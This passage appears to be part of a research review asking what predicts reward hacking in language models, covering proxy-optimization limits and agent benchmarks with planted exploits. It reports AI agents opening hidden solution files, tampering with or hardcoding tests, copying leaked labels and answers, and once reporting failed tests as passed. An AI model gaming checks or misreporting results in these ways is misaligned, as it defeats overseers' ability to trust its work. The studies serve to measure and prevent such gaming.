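The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gives an average result. At best, the policy finds the top answer among the roughly 2pM relevant ones, and the highest of that many normal draws is around σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean. Both limits apply, so the smaller one sets the maximum improvement.

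With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.01, 2pM is 6,000 and ln(6,001) is about 8.7 nats. If the budget is 4 nats, divergence is the tighter limit and the gain is at most 2.8σ. At 8.7 nats the ceiling reaches 4.2σ, and allowing more divergence does not raise it. Doubling the number of comparisons would extend the useful budget by only about 0.7 nats.

The 8.7 nats figure is an upper limit, and a real proxy may stop helping much earlier. Aouad and colleagues also show how to choose comparisons so that the optimized policy gains at least a constant multiple of σ√(min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). For very large datasets, the gains in the two results differ by a factor of only about √2. But with the numbers above, ln(p√(2M)) is only about 2.0 nats, so the point where further optimization stops helping could lie anywhere in a wide range.

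The theory also predicts that the gold reward will plateau, whereas Gao and colleagues observed it fall. An ideal proxy would score each answer at its expected gold reward given the data. Its scores would then equal the gold rewards on average for every policy, so more optimization couldn't lower the gold reward. The fall must therefore come from errors in real reward models that the ideal proxy would not have.

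To test the scaling, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimized against the proxies using best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and by reweighting the same answers to imitate KL-penalized training. They recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. With noiseless labels, a straight line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest reward. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

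A line in ln M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation, and the team's test could not distinguish the two fits for that proxy. When random noise flipped about a third of the labels, the √(ln M) fits explained 95% to 96% of the variation, and ln M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiments therefore clearly show diminishing returns to data, but they give weaker support for the exact formula.

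They also test only how high the gold reward peaks as data grow. It is still unknown whether the peak occurs near ln(pM) nats, the KL budget the theory recommends. Checking this would require an estimate of p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts. A tenfold error in p would shift ln(pM) by about 2.3 nats.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about far more capable systems. They measure how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward. Under their conditions, a highly capable agent that maximizes a proxy with too little information does worse than an uninformed policy. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and still gives valuable results. Here too, the right limit depends on how much information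 the proxy carries about the true reward.

### Excess over the proxy's limit and excess over the task's requirement

Optimization slack is the amount of optimization beyond what the task requires. Gao, Rafailov, Aouad and their colleagues all measured optimization beyond what the proxy and its training data can support.

The two can differ even in sign. Suppose training moves a model 4 nats on each of two tasks, and the target is a 90% success rate. The first task is easy and has a proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons, while the second is hard and has a proxy trained on 600. The table sets p to 0.01 and uses the ceiling ln(1 + 2pM) as the proxy's limit. It is only an illustration, because the ceiling assumes normally distributed rewards and the requirement assumes a task with two outcomes.

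| | Easy task, well-trained proxy | Hard task, poorly trained proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success rate at the start | 49% | 0.1% |
| Divergence the task requires | 0.38 nats | 5.89 nats |
| Divergence the proxy supports | 8.7 nats | 2.6 nats |
| Task-relative excess | 3.6 nats | −1.9 nats |
| Proxy-relative excess | −4.7 nats | 1.4 nats |

The slack hypothesis predicts gaming on the easy task, where the model moved much further than it needed to, whereas a proxy-relative account predicts gaming on the hard task, where the proxy stopped being a reliable guide before the model had learned the task.

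Gao's results favour the proxy-relative account. Changing the proxy moved the peak in gold reward even though the prompts and the initial policy stayed the same, so the task alone can't determine the critical amount. The comparison of policy sizes comes closest to varying difficulty with the proxy fixed. The larger policy started out better at the same prompts and had less to gain, so under the slack hypothesis its gold reward should have peaked at a lower KL divergence, but it peaked at almost the same one. This is weak evidence against the slack hypothesis, because the comparison covers only two policies and has no measured success rates.

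Experiments of this kind would support the hypothesis only if the peak in gold reward moved with the divergence the task requires while the proxy stayed fixed. A researcher could group prompts by the reference policy's honest success rate, optimize against a single proxy, and find the divergence at which gold reward peaks in each group. The slack hypothesis predicts that harder prompts will peak at a higher divergence, and that the gap will roughly equal the difference in required divergence. Gao and Aouad and their colleagues averaged over prompts of all difficulties, so their published curves can't be used to test this prediction.

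To support the hypothesis, the fall in gold reward would also have to reflect the kind of gaming the hypothesis is about. Best-of-n may select a strange answer about a tornado because the reward model mistakenly overrates it, but that is a different sort of behaviour from editing a test file. Gao and colleagues did not expect that their models could actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models could.

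Finally, the proxy would have to be about as reliable on hard prompts as on easy ones. Otherwise a change in the proxy's limit could hide the effect of the task's requirement. Rao and colleagues found a higher share of false passes on harder maths problems, which suggests that this condition often fails. If proxies generally get worse as tasks get harder, gold reward could peak earlier on hard prompts than on easy ones, the reverse of what the slack hypothesis predicts.

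## The view that tasks too hard to do honestly cause gaming: evidence from agents

The false passes that Rao and colleagues found suggest that gaming is more common on hard problems. If so, the cause may be too little capacity rather than too much. An agent that can't do the work gets nothing for failing honestly, so it can score only by using an exploit. On this view, gaming should appear at negative slack, where a system is less capable than the task requires.

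The evidence in this section comes from agents, which are language models that work over many steps with tools such as a file system or a command line. The researchers tested finished models without training them further against the score. They didn't measure slack in nats, so a harder task is used here as a proxy for a higher requirement.

In the two-route model, exploits make up a larger share of passing answers on hard tasks. This model can't by itself explain the results here, because these studies report hacks as a share of all runs, and that share would stay flat if difficulty had no effect on how often agents hack.

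### Harder games with the same ways to cheat

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play text games with access to a mock file system. They planted two exploits: a file containing the solution, and source code with a bug. In Wordle, for example, if a guess is too short, the buggy program completes it with letters from the secret word. The software records a hack whenever an agent opens the solution file or uses the bug, so nobody has to judge a transcript.

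Five models played three games at five difficulty levels, ten times per combination, for 750 games in all. Wordle went from six allowed guesses down to two, Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and the sliding-tile 15-puzzle from 5 random shuffling moves to 50. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Each rate is based on only ten games, so a single hack changes it by ten percentage points, and the overall upward trend is better evidence than any one curve.

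When Roth and colleagues used urgent prompts, telling models that they would be punished for losing or replaced if they failed, hack rates barely changed, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less. This suggests that the difficulty of the games mattered more than the stakes described in the prompt.

The Wordle result is the most informative of the three. File operations don't count as turns, so cutting the number of guesses made honest play harder without limiting agents' ability to search the files for the answer. It also gave agents fewer turns to find an exploit, so longer games can't explain the higher hack rate. However, the hardest level, which allows two guesses, is close to impossible to win honestly, because winning is mostly luck and there may be no policy that can do it reliably.

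Tower of Hanoi has the opposite problem. Three disks take at least 7 moves and seven disks take at least 127, so an agent has many more chances to explore in the harder game. Exploiting the bug, which lets an agent put a large disk on a smaller one, also saves more moves in the harder game.

### More honest work, or more chances to hack

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on data processing, log analysis, code optimization and file reconstruction. In one task, the agent must search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls.

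Each task has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variant takes more work to solve honestly, but it has the same interface and, according to Thaman, the same available exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard variants and 23 on hard ones. The hack rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models, which would be very unlikely by chance.

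The two Claude results are based on very few hacks. The confidence interval for a 0% hack rate on the standard variants extends to about 1.3%, which implies roughly 280 observations per model. If the hard variants had as many observations, the two models produced about five and three hacks, respectively.

A longer task also gives an agent more chances to hack. If the probability of hacking were the same at every tool call, going from 12 calls to 23 would nearly double a low hack rate, even if difficulty had no other effect. The table compares some of the observed rates with this prediction.

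| Model | Standard variant | Hard variant | Hard variant, if only the number of calls mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

The extra calls could account for the whole increase in the models that hacked most, but not in the six models with standard rates below 1%. With 280 observations each, those six would have hacked about 50 times on the hard variants, compared with about 16 under the constant-probability assumption. This calculation is rough because it applies median call counts from successful honest runs to all runs, but it suggests that difficulty has an effect beyond the extra calls mainly in models that seldom hack.

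The hard variants also have tighter time and memory limits, stricter output formats and more decoy files, which could also explain that remaining effect. The decoys cast some doubt on the claim that the exploits are unchanged, because the benchmark's policy for restricting file access lists decoys among the material agents should not be able to use.

Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Hack rates jumped at five steps and then levelled off, which wouldn't happen if every step had the same chance of a hack. In every task family, the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check. Uncertainty about success may therefore matter as well as the amount of work. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at five steps comes from about five hacks in 65 chains.

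### A signal that the task is going badly

If agents hack because they are failing, there should be signs of failure before the hack. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for these signs in the internal activations of three models. They had each model write short stories, none involving hacking, in which everyday tasks such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak went well or badly. They call the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story the task badness direction. To check it, they told the models that a fix had failed a given number of times. Activation along this direction rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise with the length of the test run in seconds, which was given in the same message.

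They then tracked the signal through three kinds of task. ImpossibleBench gives an agent a coding task with contradictory tests, so the agent can pass only by tampering with the tests. The second kind uses programming problems that have honest solutions, but also includes a forbidden function that returns the answer. In CheatBench, a reviewer keeps rejecting an agent's business report while a competitor's report is available to copy. The last column of the table describes the signal around the time of the hack.

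| Model and test | Hacking runs | Honest failures | Solved runs | Was the signal higher in hacking runs than in honest failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, ImpossibleBench | 48 | 48 | 20 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-27B, forbidden function | 5 | 19 | 15 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ImpossibleBench | 15 | 15 | 14 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B, forbidden function | 14 | 40 | 46 | No |
| Gemma-4-31B, ImpossibleBench | 46 | 49 | 20 | Yes, by less than in Qwen |
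| Gemma-4-31B, CheatBench | 43 | 72 | none possible | Only at the hack itself |

(The solved runs for ImpossibleBench used a version of the task without the contradiction.)

In Qwen's ImpossibleBench runs, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size during the ten turns before a hack, but it hardly rose in runs that did not hack. After the hack, it fell to about the level of runs on the solvable version. However, Qwen did not hack at any particular level of the signal, and 73% of the runs that never hacked reached the level at which the others did at some point. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore interpret task badness as pressure that builds during a run and makes hacking more likely, rather than as a threshold that triggers it.

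They also changed the signal directly. On one impossible task, Qwen hacked in 97% of runs, and subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced this to 39%. Qwen still identified the contradiction between the tests, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. This is evidence that the signal affects hacking, although the amount subtracted was about ten times the natural rise before a hack. Subtracting twice as much stopped the hacking, but Qwen then often reported failed tests as passed.

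The causal evidence from GPT-OSS is weaker. Subtracting task badness lowered its hack rate on a forbidden-function problem from 18.7% to 4.0%, but subtracting an arbitrary direction lowered it further, to 1 hack in 146 runs. Subtracting the arbitrary direction also made the model reason for much longer and raised its honest success rate to 60%. This result counts against a special role for task badness. It fits the difficulty view well, because the model hacked less when it could solve more of the task honestly. Gemma's behaviour fits too. It solved all 38 of the hardest problems the team gave it without using the forbidden function, although it had an easy exploit and spare capacity.

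Most of the evidence for a build-up still comes from ImpossibleBench, where a model can only hack or fail. Its tasks can show what a model does when stuck, but not how its hack rate changes as a solvable task gets harder. The forbidden-function test avoids this limitation, but its result for Qwen is based on five hacks.

### An impossible task with less gaming

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample in *BAITBENCH*. They asked seven agents to write programs that predict a target column in a table of synthetic data. Agents could score their programs repeatedly on a public test set, which contained a planted shortcut. The researchers then used a hidden test set without the shortcut to check whether improvements were real.

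In the first kind of task, each user or device appears in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up that user's or device's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. In the second, test rows have near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. The third has no signal because its labels are coin flips, so honest accuracy can't reliably exceed 50%. Two language model judges classified 82.5% of runs as reward hacking on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the no-signal task. If impossibility were enough to cause gaming, the no-signal task should have had the highest rate.

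The no-signal task did offer a usable shortcut. The public test file contained the correct labels, so an agent could have copied them to get a perfect public score. An agent could also keep adjusting its program until it happened to fit those labels. But the instructions expressly prohibited using the labels except through the scoring program. In the baseline condition, they did not prohibit looking up users or copying near-duplicates. The instructions in a second condition warned against both, but this reduced hacking across the benchmark by only about six percentage points.

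The judges also counted different things on different tasks. On the no-signal task, agents often read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models. The judges were told not to count this if the submitted program did not contain the leak and performed near chance on the hidden data. The 16.3%, an average of one judge's 11.7% and another's 21.0%, is therefore not the share of agents that broke the rule. On the other two tasks, an agent using an ordinary method such as nearest-neighbour prediction can copy duplicates without intending to cheat, and the judges' definition of reward hacking included exploits produced by ordinary optimization. The difference between 82.5% and 16.3% shows that an impossible task does not always produce a high hack rate, but it does not cleanly measure the effect of difficulty.

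Another comparison in the benchmark supports the difficulty view. The overall hack rate across the three tasks fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest signal easier to learn. In the smallest version of the first two tasks, the 80 training rows come from only 20 distinct sources, too few to estimate the effects of 50 input columns well. But the first task did not follow the trend, and the amount of data also affects the difficulty of one of the exploits, because a larger public test set is harder to fit by chance.

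### Difficulty inferred from the spread of rewards

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave eight models 20 real programming tasks and ran each model three times on each task. He removed later versions of the code from the environment and blocked network access, so an agent could look for the official fix but never find it. Models usually began with an honest attempt and started searching the repository's history when that stalled. They rarely looked for the fix on easy tasks, and more models tended to look for it on harder ones.

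This supports the difficulty view only if "harder" means less likely to succeed. Gui used the standard deviation of a task's rewards over repeated runs as the sign of difficulty. For a task that an agent passes with probability p, that standard deviation is

√(p(1−p))

When rewards are either 0 or 1, their standard deviation is largest, at 0.5, for a task that succeeds half the time. It is 0.3 whether a task succeeds 90% of the time or 10%, and zero if the task always fails. Gui's standard deviations reach 1.025, so his rewards can't have been just 0 and 1. But any scale with a fixed top and bottom has the same problem, because the spread shrinks when nearly every run scores at one end. Gui notes that low variance can mean a task is always solved or always failed.

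A high deviation therefore identifies tasks with uncertain outcomes, which need not be the hardest ones. Seven of the eight models tried to hack the task with a deviation of 1.025, compared with two for a task with a deviation of 0.698. This may mean that agents look for the answer most when they sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The two tasks that no model tried to hack do look easy, since one corrects an email address and the other adds a file-type label. But Gui selected all 20 tasks as hard enough to trigger hacking, so they are a poor sample for estimating how hacking varies with difficulty. His single deviation per task also can't show how hard the task is for each model.

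Searching is also harder to classify as cheating when a task calls for investigation. All eight models queried the installed software packages in a task about a faulty build configuration, and Gui accepts that this is better described as ordinary engineering. That query was the only flagged behaviour from Claude Opus 4.8, which he ran separately as a baseline. Hard tasks therefore don't make every model look for the answer, though these tasks may have been easier for Opus.

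### Separating difficulty from what changes with it

To isolate the effect of difficulty, an experiment should hold constant both the opportunities to hack and the limits on honest work, while keeping honest success possible. None of these comparisons meets all three conditions.

| Comparison | More chances to hack on the harder version? | Tighter limits on honest work? | Honest success still possible? |
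|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle with fewer guesses | No | Yes | Yes, but mostly by luck at two guesses |
| Tower of Hanoi with more disks | Yes | Not directly, though a turn limit may bind sooner | Yes |
| Hard variants in the Reward Hacking Benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ImpossibleBench against its solvable version | Yes, because failing runs continue | No | No |

Wordle therefore gives the best evidence that longer exposure doesn't fully explain the effect, and the Reward Hacking Benchmark gives the best evidence that the effect isn't limited to impossible tasks. A researcher could separate the effects of workload and budget by lengthening the task under the same limits, then tightening the limits on the same task. Recording the probability of a hack at each step, instead of whether a run contains one, would help correct for run length.

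Such an experiment would also need to measure the honest success rate on the same task with the exploit removed. Roth and colleagues instead report how often agents win the games in which they do not hack. If agents hack mainly in games they would otherwise lose, excluding those games makes the honest success rate look too high.

### Slack relative to the exploit

A defender of the slack hypothesis can reply that these studies compare an agent's capacity with what the task requires, when gaming requires only enough capacity to find and use the exploit. An agent that is far from solving a task may therefore still have plenty of slack relative to the exploit.

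The result of another Wordle experiment by Roth and colleagues fits this reply. They varied how hard it was to reach the solution file across six levels. At the easiest, the prompt gave the file's location, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. They ran each model 30 times at each level, and hack rates fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen and Kimi hacked every time when the prompt gave the location and never at any other level.

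But slack relative to the exploit doesn't explain why agents hack more as tasks get harder. Giving an agent fewer Wordle guesses leaves the solution file just as easy to open, so this kind of slack doesn't change. To explain the increase, the defender has to add that an agent compares solving the task honestly with using the exploit and tends to choose whichever is easier. Thaman explains his own results in much this way. The predictor is then how much more optimization the task requires than the exploit. In nats, this is ln(h/p), where p is the honest success rate and h is the exploit rate. It rises as the task gets harder, whereas slack relative to the task falls. The revised hypothesis therefore fits the evidence, but it no longer predicts that easier tasks produce more gaming.

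A researcher could test the revision by varying the difficulty of both the task and the exploit in the same experiment. If only the difference between the two matters, making both harder by the same number of nats should not change the balance between hacking and honest success. Roth and colleagues varied each in Wordle, but only separately.

The defender can also reply that the excess pressure acts earlier, during training. These models had finished training, so the experiments show when a model uses an exploit but not how it acquired the tendency. Too much optimization on easy training tasks could have created a habit that appears only when a later task is hard. Thaman found a hack rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model but differ in their later training, with R1-Zero's relying on reinforcement learning. The gap suggests that training matters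 a great deal, but the two training processes differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to slack.

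## The view that the exploit itself decides: how easily it is found and copied

Suppose a model is trained twice, with the same prompts and algorithm, on two scores that differ only in their flaw. Before training, the honest success rate, the headroom and the required divergence are the same in both runs. If the model games one score within 70 steps and never games the other, these measures can't explain the difference. This is the best argument that measures of effort or difficulty can't predict gaming without knowledge of the exploit, and one group has run a very similar experiment.

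### Eight runs with planted flaws

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL, in which the score has a known flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health questions). A larger language model judged each answer against a written list of criteria and gave it a clean score. A second judge checked for one planted feature and added 0.5 if it found it. The team used the total for training but recorded the clean score and the bonus separately.

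The four features were lexical bias (particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free"), tone (warm closing remarks), self-praise (praise of the answer itself) and format (a rigid three-part layout). Pairing each feature with two datasets gave eight settings.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of gaming to the first step at which two signals both pass a threshold:

- **Reward gap:** the average total score minus the average clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, this is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers do. The thresholds are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12.
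- **Shortcut prevalence:** the share of answers scoring at least 0.99 in total whose text matches a pattern for the planted feature. The thresholds are 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

They average each signal over five steps and try all 12 pairs of thresholds. The reported onset is the step that comes up most often, or the earliest if there is a tie.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio |
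|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | No gaming | | |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No gaming | | |

The starting model, prompts and bonus size were the same within each dataset, yet the onset ranged from step 68 to step 460 on HealthBench and from step 116 to step 478 on VerInstruct.

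The rule identifies when a shortcut spread, not when it did damage, because it does not require the clean score to fall. The damage varied across runs. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4. The lexical and tone runs ended at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly better than the starting model but worse than the run without a bonus.

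### Why some shortcuts appear early

Wang and colleagues call the ease with which training finds a shortcut its discoverability. They suggest that it depends on whether the shortcut tends to appear in good answers. To measure this, they compute an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any run had reached its onset:

odds ratio = (odds of the shortcut among successful answers) / (odds of the shortcut among unsuccessful answers)

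An answer is successful if its clean score is above 0.5. A shortcut that appeared in 5% of successful answers and 9% of unsuccessful ones would have an odds ratio of 0.53, the value for self-praise on VerInstruct. Training makes whole answers more likely, so a feature that often accompanies success becomes more common, while one that usually accompanies failure becomes less common unless its bonus offsets this effect.

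In both datasets, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset, but this pattern comes from only six runs of one 4-billion-parameter model. If the ratio were unrelated to onset, two sets of three runs would both fall in this order about once in 36 times. The two sets also aren't fully independent, since self-praise came last in both. The three earliest onsets have ratios close to 1, which means almost no association with success. The evidence is therefore stronger that shortcuts found in bad answers spread slowly than that shortcuts found in good answers spread quickly.

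A further test weakens the result. The team repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the format shortcut on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical shortcut on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. These results contradict the team's report that the relation holds at every bonus size. The comparison crosses datasets, so the order within each dataset could still hold, but the odds ratio does not seem to work as a general scale of discoverability.

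The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a shortcut is to begin with. A feature can have a ratio of 1 whether it appears in one answer in ten or one in ten thousand. Wang and colleagues think rarity explains the two settings in which no gaming appeared. Warm closings are natural in health advice, where the tone shortcut took hold at step 68, but unusual in VerInstruct's tasks, where it never did. How easily an exploit is found therefore depends on the task and the model as well as on the exploit itself.

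*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives a more direct example of rarity. In one run, the model had not been seeded with the exploit beforehand, and only 5 of its 76,800 sampled answers used it. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers it samples, so it had few chances to reinforce the exploit, and the exploit never spread.

### How fast a shortcut spreads

In the same paper, exploitability means how fast a shortcut spreads after onset. In five of the six runs with gaming, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format shortcut on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. The size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast shortcuts spread.

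Wang and colleagues suspected that the layout was hard for a small model to produce, so they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time for the lexical feature, 98.7% of the time for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the layout. This fits their explanation, though only one feature was both slow to spread and hard to produce.

The test also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Qwen3-4B could praise its own answer almost whenever asked, yet self-praise had the latest onset in both datasets. Predicting gaming therefore requires measuring the exploit rate h under ordinary prompts, rather than just testing whether the model can carry out the exploit.

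### Wrong answers that many prompts accept

Training can find an exploit without favouring it over honest answers. In the two-route model, the route with the least divergence keeps exploits at a fixed share of passing answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) study why real training can change that share.

Li and colleagues define the hack fraction as the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the checker accepts it, averaged over prompts. For a single prompt this is h/(p+h), where p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer and h is the probability that it gives a wrong answer the checker accepts. Their task is single-digit multiplication, with 64 prompts and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they can compute the model's full distribution over answers exactly. On each prompt the checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong one. The checker's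 error rate therefore stays fixed while they vary how many prompts share the same wrong answer.

The hack fraction was 0.128 before training. Training lowered it to 0.025 when every prompt had its own wrong answer, but it ended at 0.160 when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

Three prompts are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the model answers 77, which is wrong, with probability 0.1 on each prompt, and its answers pass the checker half the time. Each reward counts relative to the prompt's average, as in GRPO, so 77 scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 where the checker accepts it and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 where the checker rejects it. Multiplying by how often the model gives this answer turns these into pushes of +0.05 and −0.05. All three prompts use the same network, so suppose that a push on one carries over fully to the others. The average push on 77 is then:

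- if one prompt accepts it: (0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05)/3 ≈ −0.017
- if two prompts accept it: (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05)/3 ≈ +0.017
- if all three accept it: (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = +0.05

In the first case, 77 becomes less likely even on the prompt that rewards it, because the other two prompts outweigh that reward. In general, under these assumptions, the push is positive if the share of prompts that accept the wrong answer is larger than the pass rate. The push can therefore change direction during training. Once the pass rate reaches 80%, an answer that two of the three prompts accept gets a negative push.

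Correct answers mostly differ between prompts, so each gets its push mainly from its own prompt. A correct answer with probability 0.4 gets a push of 0.4 × 0.5/3, or about 0.067, which is more than 77 gets even when it is accepted on all three prompts. With 64 prompts, the push on the correct answer shrinks to about 0.003, while the push on a wrong answer accepted on every prompt is still 0.05.

To check that the shared network was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the model. The hack fraction then hardly depended on how many prompts shared the wrong answer.

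The amplification is less well established than the suppression. The 0.160 figure is an average over ten runs that ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median run ended below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs amplified the shared wrong answer, by 0.6 on average, while training still suppressed the unshared ones. At even higher learning rates, the unshared ones grew too. In nearly all the settings the team tried, more sharing led to more hacking, but whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate.

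To predict the result, we also need to know whether the model tends to give the wrong answer on the same prompts where the checker accepts it, not just how many such prompts there are. In another set of runs, the starting model gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, and training at the standard learning rate suppressed that answer unless the checker accepted it on every prompt. In the main experiment, earlier training had concentrated the wrong answer on the prompts where the checker accepted it, so training on the other prompts suppressed it less.

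Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted both a shared wrong answer and a different wrong answer for each prompt. Each repair removed 64 errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the shared answer was removed and 90.9% when the separate ones were, and the gap was 38 percentage points at the higher learning rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which reports Egashira's arithmetic experiments, also finds that the checker's overall error rate poorly predicts how training will turn out.

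All these results come from a network with about 100,000 parameters and from exploits that the researchers planted. Li and colleagues suggest that their account might explain why studies of language models disagree. Rewriting test.py works on every Countdown problem, whereas the false passes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* are specific to each task. They have not tested this explanation on language models.

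### A few examples of cheating

Khalifa and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that familiarity with an exploit matters. They removed the few hacks from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then repeated the reinforcement learning with the same task and algorithm. The model's hacking rate stayed near zero instead of reaching 96%, and it solved about 78% of the problems legitimately, more than in any of their other attempts to prevent hacking.

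All the fine-tuned models still had hacking rates near zero when reinforcement learning began. But even a small rise in the exploit rate can greatly reduce how far training has to move a model. If the examples raised h from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence needed to cheat every time would fall from 13.8 nats to 6.9.

The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data also mattered. In a separate test on three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three models began hacking later with 5% than with the larger shares. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate also levelled off at about 19% with 5%, compared with 45% to 52% with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, so the share affected only how soon it began hacking.

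Cheating examples affected models differently. With the original data, Qwen3-8B also passed 96%, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. So knowing that an exploit is in the training data isn't enough to predict what a particular model will do. The difficulty view also explains part of this result, because o4-mini, which wrote the solutions, tended to cheat when it couldn't find a correct one.

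The habit carried over to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models problems from two collections, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset, and let them see up to three tests per problem. A language model then judged which solutions passed those tests by cheating, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Cheating on HumanEval | Cheating on LeetCodeDataset |
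|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

If difficulty alone drove gaming, the LeetCode rates should be higher. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the exploit, which they think is harder to carry out successfully on harder problems. That would support the view in this section, but they did not test it, and it isn't obvious why it should be true, since returning three visible answers takes much the same code however hard the problem is. The rates are also shares of passing solutions, so fewer honest passes on harder problems would by themselves raise them. For the rates to fall, successful exploits must have become rarer by a larger factor than honest passes did. The comparison doesn't show why that happened, because the collections differ in ways other than difficulty.

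### Exploits that nobody has identified

These experiments changed the exploit, or the model's familiarity with it, but kept the task the same. They show that a forecast based only on the task will miss large differences between runs, but they don't rule out an effect of difficulty. In their Wordle experiments, Roth and colleagues made the game harder without changing the exploit, and hack rates rose.

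The larger problem is practical, because developers often have no list of the exploits in their environments. Wang, Li and their colleagues could measure exploit rates because they had planted the exploits, and Khalifa and colleagues had built an environment with a known loophole. But the annotators in *BenchShield* (2026), who reviewed 456 agent runs, repeatedly found an exploit that was missing from the study's list of types. A file submitted by the agent could run the agent's own code when the checker loaded it during the evaluation.

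Even a known exploit can be too rare to measure in advance. At a rate of 5 in 76,800, a test of 1,000 answers would have about a 6% chance of containing at least one example. A measured rate may not be enough for a forecast either, since *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) finds that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine when hacking takes over. The odds ratio in CHERRL is limited as a forecast because it uses the first 60 steps of the run it is meant to predict.

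A developer who knows about the exploit may also have little need to forecast its use, because removing it can be better. Thaman found that simple changes to the environment cut hacking by 88% without lowering task success. Forecasts would be most valuable for undiscovered exploits, but nobody can measure how often models use them.

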